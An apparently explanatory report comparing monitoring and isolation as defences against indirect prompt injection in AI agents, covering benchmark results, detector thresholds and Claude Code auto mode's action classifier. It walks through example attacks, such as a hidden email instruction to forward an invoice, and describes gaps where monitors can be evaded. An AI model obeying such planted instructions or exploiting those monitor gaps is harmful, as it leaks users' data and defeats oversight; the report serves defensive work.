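# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls versus isolating the agents: how reliable each defence is against prompt injection

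## How a hidden instruction becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that let a large language model operate tools such as an email account, a browser or a command line. The attacker reaches the agent indirectly, by writing instructions into something it will later read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. The agent may then carry them out instead of, or alongside, the task its user gave it. The attack can make an agent send money or leak a file, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

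Defenders have two broad options, monitoring and isolation. In monitoring, a separate program called a "guardrail" checks the text coming into the agent or the actions going out, and warns about or blocks anything suspicious. Isolation limits what the agent can read, change or contact. These limits are enforced outside the model, so they hold whatever the model decides. The two defences fail in different ways, which are easier to see in an example.

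### The invoice

Suppose a user asks an email assistant that can read, search and send mail to summarise her inbox. One of her twenty unread messages is from a stranger and looks like an ordinary enquiry. But it contains an instruction near the bottom, perhaps in white type on a white background, for any assistant processing the mailbox to forward the latest invoice to an outside address before finishing the summary.

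The agent then follows the loop that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request enter the model's context, the running text it works from. The model then produces a tool call, a request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here, the call is to read the inbox. Ordinary software runs the function and appends the result, the tool output, to the context. The model generates its next step from everything in the context, including the stranger's paragraph. If the attack works, the model searches for the invoice, then calls the forwarding function with the invoice and the stranger's address as arguments. The mail software runs this call like any other. The model then writes a good summary, and the user's screen may not show that the invoice was forwarded.

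A model can act on an instruction in its data even when no attacker put it there. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, and told the model never to answer requests it found in emails. They then asked it only for a summary, but when it came to an email from a colleague called Daniel asking for a confirmation, it issued the call to send him one.

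### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A conventional program takes commands and data through separate inputs, but an agent's model receives both in one sequence of text. Labels mark where the user's words stop and the tool output starts, but the labels are also text, and the model learns from examples how much weight to give them.

Zverev and colleagues measured how well models learn to tell instructions from data. They put a short question, such as what a group of crows is called, either among the model's instructions or inside the data it was supposed to process. The answer ("murder") is unlikely to appear by chance in, say, a sentiment analysis, so its presence shows that the model obeyed the question. The separation score is the share of questions a model ignored in the data, out of those it answered when they were among its instructions. Nine models scored between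 13% and 73% with plain prompts. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered when placed among their instructions fell from 67.8% to 50%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The more lasting finding is that training improved separation without making it complete, and made the models less useful.

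*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that an injected instruction works because it sounds like something the user would say. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which label a passage carried, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they labelled a whole conversation as the user's, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as 85% "reasoning" and only 2% "user". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The researchers studied one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, most closely, but found the same pattern in the others they tried.

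Security engineers have seen data mistaken for commands before, most famously in SQL injection. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types as a name directly into a database query, the visitor can type a piece of query language and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure before inserting the visitor's text. The text can then no longer change that structure, so nobody has to recognise a malicious name. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, which also exploit systems that treat data as commands. They conclude that in each case structural defences succeeded where detection had not.

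SQL injection can be prevented because SQL defines which symbols are commands, but English has no such rule. "Please forward the latest invoice" is the same sentence whether it comes from the user or a stranger, and an assistant has to understand it in both cases to be useful. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how models work, since they only ever predict the next token (a word or part of one) from those before it. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone can trick into using privileges they lack on their behalf.

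He says that injection may never be fully preventable, though no one has proved that full prevention is impossible, and Zverev and colleagues hope that new model architectures will fix the problem. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also treats injection as a problem with no one-time solution, and anyone choosing a defence today should plan for a model that will sometimes follow injected instructions.

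### Where a defender can step in

An injection can first be stopped after the software fetches the stranger's message and before the message reaches the model. A text detector, usually a small classifier, scores the message for signs of injection. In the deployments that *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes, the system responds to a flag by either dropping the tool output or stopping the task until a human reviews it. This is the easiest defence to add, since neither the agent nor its model has to change. Most detectors receive only the text, without the user's request, and they miss some attacks.

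An action monitor checks each tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. *StepGuard* (2026) places its guard model at this point. Suppose the proposed call would forward an invoice to an unfamiliar address. If the monitor also has the user's request, "Summarise my inbox", the mismatch is plain. However, the agent has to wait while the monitor checks every call, and a legitimate task may include calls that look just as odd.

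An invocation log records each call's arguments, result, time and permission decision, but it doesn't stop the call, and by the time anyone reads the entry, the stranger has the invoice. The company can still use the log to find out what data left and which other mailboxes got the same message. David C adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so a run of failed calls can reveal them early.

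The remaining option is to limit what the call can reach. If the assistant has no permission to send mail while it summarises, or may send only to the user's existing contacts, the forwarding call fails even if the paragraph has fooled the model. This limit can be a policy check written in a few lines of ordinary code, with no model involved in the decision. It is harder to set when the user asks the assistant to "deal with" her inbox, because that task includes sending mail to strangers.

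Developers can also train the model to discount instructions in data. This makes the agent less likely to obey a hidden instruction, and the defences above deal with the cases where it still does.

### Four meanings of "independent"

A monitor is more useful if an attack that works on the agent does not also work on the monitor. Defenders who are told that a monitor is independent should ask in what way.

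A monitor can be separate from the agent in four ways. It may run as a separate program under a separate account, so that a hijacked agent with a command line cannot switch it off or edit its settings. It may use a different model, so that wording that fools the agent need not fool the monitor, though it may if the two models learned from similar data. It may receive information the attacker did not write, such as the user's request, or not receive the text the attacker did write. It may also be able to block a call without the agent's cooperation.

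These come apart in practice:

| Arrangement | Own process | Own weights | Own information | Own authority to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the agent's model reads the same inbox and sends alerts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text detector drops flagged messages | Yes | Yes | No, it scores the attacker's text | Yes |
| A different model judges the call against the user's request, without the emails | Yes | Yes | Mostly; the call's arguments may carry the attacker's words | Yes |
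| Policy check on recipients | Yes | No model involved | Yes, a fixed list | Yes |

Information is the easiest of the four to overlook. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose not to use a language model to score the tests in *AgentDojo*, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the scorer. The same could happen to any monitor that is a language model and reads the attacker's text, even if it runs on its own server with its own weights.

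Narisetty and colleagues judge defences against the reference monitor, a standard from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Running a monitor as a separate process with the power to block actions does much to meet the first two requirements. A language model with billions of weights is too large to meet the third.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

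This report uses a threat model close to the one Narisetty and colleagues call standard. The attacker writes the content of at least one source the agent reads. They may know how the system works, including which monitor it uses, and may revise their text until it gets through. An attack revised against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. The attacker cannot alter the user's request, the model's weights or the code that enforces permissions. Many published tests assume a weaker attacker. Liu, for example, replays fixed attacks from public collections, and therefore calls the resulting detection figures upper bounds.

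This account makes two important simplifications. It treats the user's own words as trusted, although a user can paste in a stranger's text without reading it. It also considers only harmful actions. If the stranger's paragraph instead told the assistant to describe his company as a reliable supplier, the summary would be wrong, but the agent would make no suspicious call for an action monitor or permission check to block. Debenedetti and colleagues give the similar example of a hotel listing that instructs the agent to recommend that hotel.

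### Counting the errors

One of Liu's test sets holds 432 tool outputs with an injection and 585 without. Suppose a monitor produced these counts on it (the split is invented, for illustration):

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 324 | 108 | 432 |
| Harmless outputs | 6 | 579 | 585 |

The detection rate is 324/432, or 75%, so the miss rate is 25%. The false-positive rate is 6/585, or about 1% of the harmless items. This differs from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how rare attacks are.

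Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs, so the false-alarm rate per task can be much higher than the rate per output. If the assistant fetches twenty harmless emails one at a time to summarise them, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that the task is blocked is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Attack success rate measures a later stage, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. For a text detector, it equals the miss rate multiplied by the chance that the agent obeys a missed injection. If the monitor above misses 25% of injections and the agent obeys 40% of those, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. A poor detector can therefore look good if the agent rarely obeys injections. The 40% can't be taken from tests without the detector, because the injections it misses may be more or less persuasive than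 average.

### AgentDojo and BIPIA

Most of the figures that defenders quote come from a few test sets, and two of them appear constantly. One is AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools. Its first release had 97 user tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting (the office suite had 40 tasks and 6 goals, for instance), which gave 629 security cases. The current version has over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, code inspects the simulated environment. In a case like the invoice, it would look for a message sent to the attacker's address. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, which exposes defences that gain security by stopping the agent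 from doing its job.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark of 86,250 test prompts. The prompts ask for news summaries or for answers to questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, with instructions from a list of 250 planted at the start, middle or end of the material. BIPIA scores the model's written reply, and no tool runs. Its results can therefore show whether a model follows planted text or a detector spots it, but not whether an agent would carry out the instruction through a tool call.

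### How often injections turn up on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for known prompt-injection phrasings in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and human reviewers then examined the results. Most of the matches were harmless writing about prompt injection. The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to get AI systems to recommend a business, and notices telling AI systems to keep out. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the growth could be from a very low base.

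*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive, or about 8 per million. The site's own operator had placed four in five of the injections. The search started from known phrases, so it misses unusual wordings, and the study does not cover email, where an attacker can pick the victim. In a million pages like these, a text detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless pages and catch at most 8 containing injections that this search could find.

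## Screening incoming text: choosing and measuring a detector

Almost everything an agent reads is harmless, so a text detector has to catch the rare attack while raising very few false alarms. Published scores predict this poorly. When Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive, the detector with the best score on the BIPIA benchmark missed nearly every injection in another benchmark, AgentDojo.

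### From score to flag

Most text detectors are small language models trained on examples of injected and harmless text. PIGuard, an open-source detector, has 184 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it is small enough to run on every tool output. Detectors are usually fast enough to use. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's detector, Prompt Guard 2, takes 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, and that a smaller version takes 19.

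The detector gives each tool output a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold, usually 0.5, and flags the output if the score is higher. In LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source toolkit, a web page that Prompt Guard 2 flags never enters the agent's context.

Dropping an output also discards the harmless text around the injection. If a mail tool returns twenty messages as one output, a single flag means the assistant loses all twenty. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and found only six that could locate the injected segment.

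Some developers use a detector's flags as information instead of blocking text automatically. By default, Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender*, an add-on for a popular agent framework, records the flags and passes every tool result through unchanged. It replaces flagged text only if the developer turns blocking on. The company behind Sheltron, one of the detectors Liu tested, describes its model as a signal for other systems and tells users to enforce permissions separately, at the point where the agent acts.

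Detectors can also read only a limited length of text, between 512 and 2,048 tokens for those in Liu's test. Most of them cut off longer text, so they may never score an injection at the bottom of a long email. Prompt Guard and Sheltron score long text in pieces and use the highest score. This covers the whole email, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Setting the threshold

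Raising a detector's threshold reduces both false alarms and detections. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured this trade-off for the first version of Prompt Guard. At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. They doubted that any company would accept wrongly blocking 3% of its customers' requests. To lower the false-positive rate to 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and the detection rate fell to 12.8%.

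They recommend starting from the false-positive rate that the defender can tolerate. For each detector, the defender scores a large set of harmless outputs and sets the threshold so that only the chosen share (say 1%) scores above it. The defender can then compare detectors by the detection rate each achieves at its threshold.

The harmless outputs used to set the threshold should be different from those used to test it. Jacob and colleagues used the same data for both and say in hindsight that they should not have. Liu did too, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would in use, where the threshold has to be set before the data arrives.

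Many papers report a different number, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen injected item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. PIGuard has an AUC of 0.83 on Liu's AgentDojo test. At the default threshold it catches 73.1% of the injections but flags 20% of the harmless outputs. With false alarms held to 1%, it catches only 2.1% of the injections, because a few harmless outputs score at least as high as almost all of them.

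### Building a test from an agent's own tool outputs

To count false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are known to be harmless and look exactly as an agent would receive them. Liu got 339 such outputs from AgentDojo, which lists a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran those calls in the simulated environment, without a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. The outputs were harmless because nobody had planted an injection in the environment.

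Liu then planted an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart, and harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching each output for the attack's wording. But AgentDojo breaks long lines in new places when it prints a tool's result, so the search labelled every output that carried one of the main attacks as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

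The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Its answer key covers 675 tasks and provided 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu took instructions from InjecAgent, an older collection of 62 attacks, and added them to product names, which marketplace sellers write themselves. This produced 584 injected outputs. Liu also tested the detectors on emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA.

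### What the detectors caught

These are the results for five of the fifteen detectors. The "blocked" columns use each detector's default threshold and count a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. The "caught" columns use the threshold that gives each detector a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | Harmless τ-bench tasks blocked | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
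|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team that picked its detector by BIPIA score would have chosen PIGuard, which ranks thirteenth of the fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and only 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, so even a test on one agent is a poor guide to detection on another. Sheltron's detection rate was 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench, while Prismor's was higher on AgentDojo.

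False alarms were much more predictable. The ranking by false-positive rate on AgentDojo largely held on τ-bench, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. A defender can therefore rule out some detectors with a simple test on harmless text alone, provided that text comes from tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, an older detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

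The table may overstate how much the best detectors catch at their default settings. Horizon-Labs has a false-alarm rate below 1% at its default threshold, so reaching 1% means lowering the threshold, which can increase detection but not reduce it. A team that keeps the default threshold may therefore catch less than the 82.2% in the table.

The AgentDojo sample is also smaller than its 585 harmless outputs suggest. Liu ran the same calls once for each of three attack templates and counts an output as harmless only if it matches the clean version, so the 585 are 195 outputs counted three times. The 1% threshold depends on the one or two with the highest scores. The sample also leaves out the clean versions of outputs where an attacker could have inserted text, such as emails and calendar entries. PIGuard flags 29.5% of all the clean outputs but only 20% of these 195, so it raises more false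 alarms on the ones left out. The large gap between PIGuard and Horizon-Labs is safe to rely on, but the small one between Prismor (72.2%) and Wolf Defender (73.8%) is not.

### What the training data explains

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 31% of its clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in its training half. It contained none of the attacks in the test half. Liu measured the 95.1% only on those, so PIGuard had not memorised the attacks it was tested on. But the same researchers wrote the attacks in both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test was very close to PIGuard's training data.

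Liu then tested whether PIGuard was better at detecting attacks it had seen in training. Its training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, where the attacks are inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. The test would have revealed a large benefit from training on an attack, but with only nine unfamiliar attacks, it could have missed a small one.

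Horizon-Labs, by contrast, came first on both agent benchmarks without any sign that it had trained on their attacks. Liu searched the five public datasets of injected documents and tool responses in its training set and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data, and that training on the attack itself matters much less.

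Two cases are weak support for a general rule about detectors, and besides having different training data, Horizon-Labs is newer and larger than PIGuard and can read longer text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause because it changes only the detector's training data. The researchers tested PIGuard on a new set of injections, then retrained it on examples from that set. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, rose from 0.52 to 0.94 after one pass through the data. A 184-million-parameter model can evidently learn the task, but the 0.94 was measured on the same kind of text used for retraining, so it has the same weakness as PIGuard's BIPIA score.

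PIGuard is not the only detector with this problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple detectors on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The detectors had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out examples from the same datasets. When Fomin left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the AUCs fell to between 0.83 and 0.92.

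A likely reason is that many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A detector can then score well by learning which dataset a text came from, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not claim this is the cause, because removing the most suspicious features barely changed the scores. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

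The same caution applies to developers' own figures. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. They measured this on a private English set of direct jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), which are often blunt and repetitive. Liu measured 69.4% and 57.9% on tool outputs. Both sets of figures can be right, but only Liu's were measured on the kind of text an agent's detector would screen.

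### Mozilla.ai's recommendation

In November 2025 Mozilla.ai, a company set up by Mozilla, published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* It tested open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect prompt injection. That conclusion was reasonable, since PIGuard caught 96% of the injected emails and 94% of the injected tables, and no other detector did well on both without flagging far more of the harmless text.

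Liu's search shows that PIGuard had been trained on BIPIA emails and tables, although Mozilla.ai presented the test as new to the detectors. BIPIA's scripts produced only attacks, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, none of which came from an agent.

PIGuard also raised false alarms in Mozilla.ai's tests, which reported precision (the share of alarms that were real) rather than a false-positive rate. On the email test, its precision was 79%. Since PIGuard caught 96% of 11,250 attacks, it must have raised about 2,900 false alarms, or one for every four harmless prompts. The rate was the same on the table test. The precision looked tolerable because attacks made up at least half of each test.

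### Why harmless outputs set off alarms

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the confirmation "Password updated", and PIGuard gives it a score of 1.00. If the system drops flagged outputs or stops the task, the bill may go unpaid although nothing malicious has happened.

Some false alarms come from single words. For *InjecGuard*, the paper describing the detector now called PIGuard, Li and Liu (2024) wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". The open detectors of the time classified fewer than 60% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. To fix this in their own detector, Li and Liu ran it on each token in its vocabulary separately and recorded which ones it flagged as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences from those tokens and added them to the training data.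 The resulting detector did much better on such sentences, but it flags the password confirmation, which suggests that the improvement on prose did not carry over to tool outputs.

Formatting also causes false alarms. AgentDojo prints its results in YAML, a format that labels each value with a key. When Liu removed the keys, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 6.7% and its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron's detector accepts a label for the text's source, and changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Such changes take little effort and are worth trying before rejecting a detector. However, PIGuard still caught only 3% of AgentDojo's injections when Liu held false alarms to 1%.

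Length is another possible cause. *PIShield* (2025) reports that several research detectors raise false alarms extremely often on long documents. Real agents read long web pages and reports, while the outputs in AgentDojo and τ-bench are tidy synthetic records. A detector that passes Liu's test could therefore still perform poorly in use.

### How false alarms add up over a task

If each output has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, a task with *n* outputs has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. The 18% chance of blocking the twenty-email inbox comes from this formula. With *f* at 1%, the chance is 5% for a task with five outputs and 63% for a long research task with a hundred.

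It is more useful to start from the share of tasks in which a company will accept false alarms and work back to a false-positive rate per output. If it will accept them in 5% of tasks, and a typical task has twenty outputs, the rate must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26% per output. The customary 1% is almost four times that limit.

The formula overestimates how many tasks are blocked because it assumes false alarms are independent, when they tend to cluster in the same tasks. It also ignores variation in task length. AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average, so by the formula PIGuard's 29.5% false-positive rate would block about 71% of tasks, but Liu measured 59.8%. The formula is good enough for choosing a target, but the defender should count blocked tasks directly before relying on the result.

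Liu counted blocked tasks in replays, without running an agent, but a real agent might find a way around a missing output. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested this with a live agent on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The agent completed 89.5% of harmless tasks without a detector and 54.4% with PIGuard. That loss is smaller than the replays suggest, but few companies would accept it.

### Why most alarms are false

Horizon-Labs' detector has a detection rate of 82.2% on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate. If an agent read 1,000,000 tool outputs and 100 of them were injected, a detector with those rates would catch about 82 injections and flag about 10,000 harmless outputs. Only about 0.8% of the alarms would be real, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to check them all.

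The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed injection rate of one in 10,000. For half of them to be real, about 1.2% of all outputs would have to be injected. A company under sustained attack could see that rate, but it is far above what searches of the public web have found.

A stricter threshold helps, at a price. Jacob and colleagues measured their own detector, built on an eight-billion-parameter model, at four false-positive rates. Newer detectors have overtaken its scores, but they show the shape of the trade. Applied to the same million outputs, they give:

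| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Even at the strictest setting, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and the detector now misses over half of the attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If a person has to review them, the detector can be useless, because nobody can review 10,000 alarms to find 82 attacks, and the reviewer will probably stop reading them carefully. If the software silently drops each flagged output, no review is needed, and the same detector can be tolerable if few enough tasks fail as a result.

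### Attacks that detectors miss

AgentDojo's attacks all try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes injections that distort the answer to the user's question, and others that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of the unrelated-task injections. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other exceeded 20%. These injections matter less to a defender worried about stolen invoices than to one whose agent writes summaries that people rely on.

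One possible remedy is to give the detector the user's request. Liu gave the request and one tool output to two general-purpose models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, these models detected between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks. They did worse than the Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender detectors, which have about 308 million parameters each and are not given the request.

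The judges might do better with a different question. Liu used one wording, which asked about actions, and one of the judges caught 1% of the BIPIA injections that distort an answer. Fomin tried four wordings on Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of Liu's judges. Detection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives. A judge's score therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model, and a defender who edits the prompt has to measure the judge again.

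All of these detection rates are upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed in advance, not adapted to each detector. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker, which is another reason to give them more weight than the detection rates.

The same caution applies to the best result on AgentDojo. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "sanitizer" that cleans tool outputs before the agent reads them. It caught 99.5% of the injections and raised no false alarms, but required about five times as much generated text. AgentDojo's attacks come from a short list of templates. Wang and colleagues found that all five of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on templates, while 14 of 37 published attack papers use automated search to find wording that works. The sanitizer's score is therefore weak evidence that it would catch attacks found by such a search.

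### Measuring a detector on your own agent

Liu's study has one author, covers no commercial services and uses simulated tools, so its percentages will not carry over to another company's agent. Other companies can still use its method, and Liu has released the code. Doing the easier steps first can rule out most candidate detectors before the more demanding steps begin.

1. Collect harmless tool outputs from the agent itself. Run known-correct tool calls in a test environment that no outsider can write to, and save the results exactly as the agent would receive them, including the formatting. If a detector raises no false alarms on *N* independent outputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. Liu's 339 clean outputs can therefore only show that a rate is below about 0.9%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes around 3,000.

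2. Decide what share of harmless tasks the detector may block, and convert it into a false-positive rate per output using the length of a typical task.

3. Run every candidate on the harmless outputs, with labels and markup set as its documentation recommends. Set each threshold on half of the tasks and check it on the other half, counting blocked tasks as well as flagged outputs. Drop any detector that cannot meet the target.

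4. Plant attacks in the fields that strangers can really write to, such as email bodies, product names and calendar entries. Run the same calls again and label as injected whatever has changed. Include attacks that distort an answer if the agent's users depend on its answers, and put some near the end of long documents.

5. Measure detection at the thresholds from step 3, separately for each tool and each kind of attack. An average can hide a tool on which the detector catches nothing.

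6. Search the detector's training data for the test attacks, if its developer has published it. If not, write new attacks, because a good score on a public benchmark may come from practice on that benchmark.

7. Run the surviving detector on live traffic with blocking turned off, and read a sample of what it flags. Real outputs will be messier than the test set, and the threshold will probably need to move. Then have someone who knows which detector is in place try to get an attack past it, before anyone turns blocking on and counts on it.

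## Judging each tool call before it runs

Hidden instructions are hard for a text detector to recognise because an attacker can phrase them in so many ways. But an instruction does no damage until the agent tries to send, change or delete something, and an action monitor checks each of those actions before it runs.

The best-documented action monitor in wide use is auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the developer to approve these actions. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March as a preview on one paid plan. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*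 (2026). It was still optional then on the Enterprise plan and for API users, though Anthropic planned to make it the default there too.

### Calls that skip the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts tool calls into three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching code, run without a check. So do commands that the user has chosen always to allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip the classifier.
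- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Checking them would slow down routine coding, and the developer can review the changes through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A hijacked agent can therefore read a file of passwords unchecked, and the classifier can first prevent a theft when the agent tries to send the passwords out. The agent can also plant harmful code in a project file. If it then runs that file, the classifier receives both the edit and the command, and is instructed to judge the code that will run. But if the developer runs the file later, auto mode does not check that run.

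### A quick filter and a slower second look

The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging, running code from an outside repository or pushing changes directly to a team's main branch. By default, only the repository the developer is working in is trusted, but a company can add its own servers and storage.

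Under the prompt, the classifier should also treat anything the agent decided by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

The model first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately, without any reasoning step. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same prompt again, but the final instruction is now to reason before deciding.

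If the second answer is also to block the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. A false alarm usually causes only one retry, which is much less disruptive than a text detector stopping the whole task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. These limits also restrict how many variations of a harmful command a hijacked agent can try.

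### What the classifier does not see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's prose, because the agent could persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. Auto mode also removes the tool outputs, where an attacker's text would be.

Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier receives only the user's request and the agent's command, which sends passwords to an unfamiliar address. That is enough for it to block the command without seeing the file.

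This gives the classifier its own information, which is the kind of independence that monitors most often lack. However, it may share the agent's weights, because in March it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that developers could also choose for the agent. Some of the attacker's words can also reach the classifier if the agent copies them into a call's arguments.

However, the classifier cannot determine where an argument came from. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, but an attacker has changed the account number on it. The payment the agent proposes matches the user's request, and without the invoice or the user's records, the classifier cannot detect that the account is wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that cancels "job abc123" when the user never named a job. The classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. Anthropic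 accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

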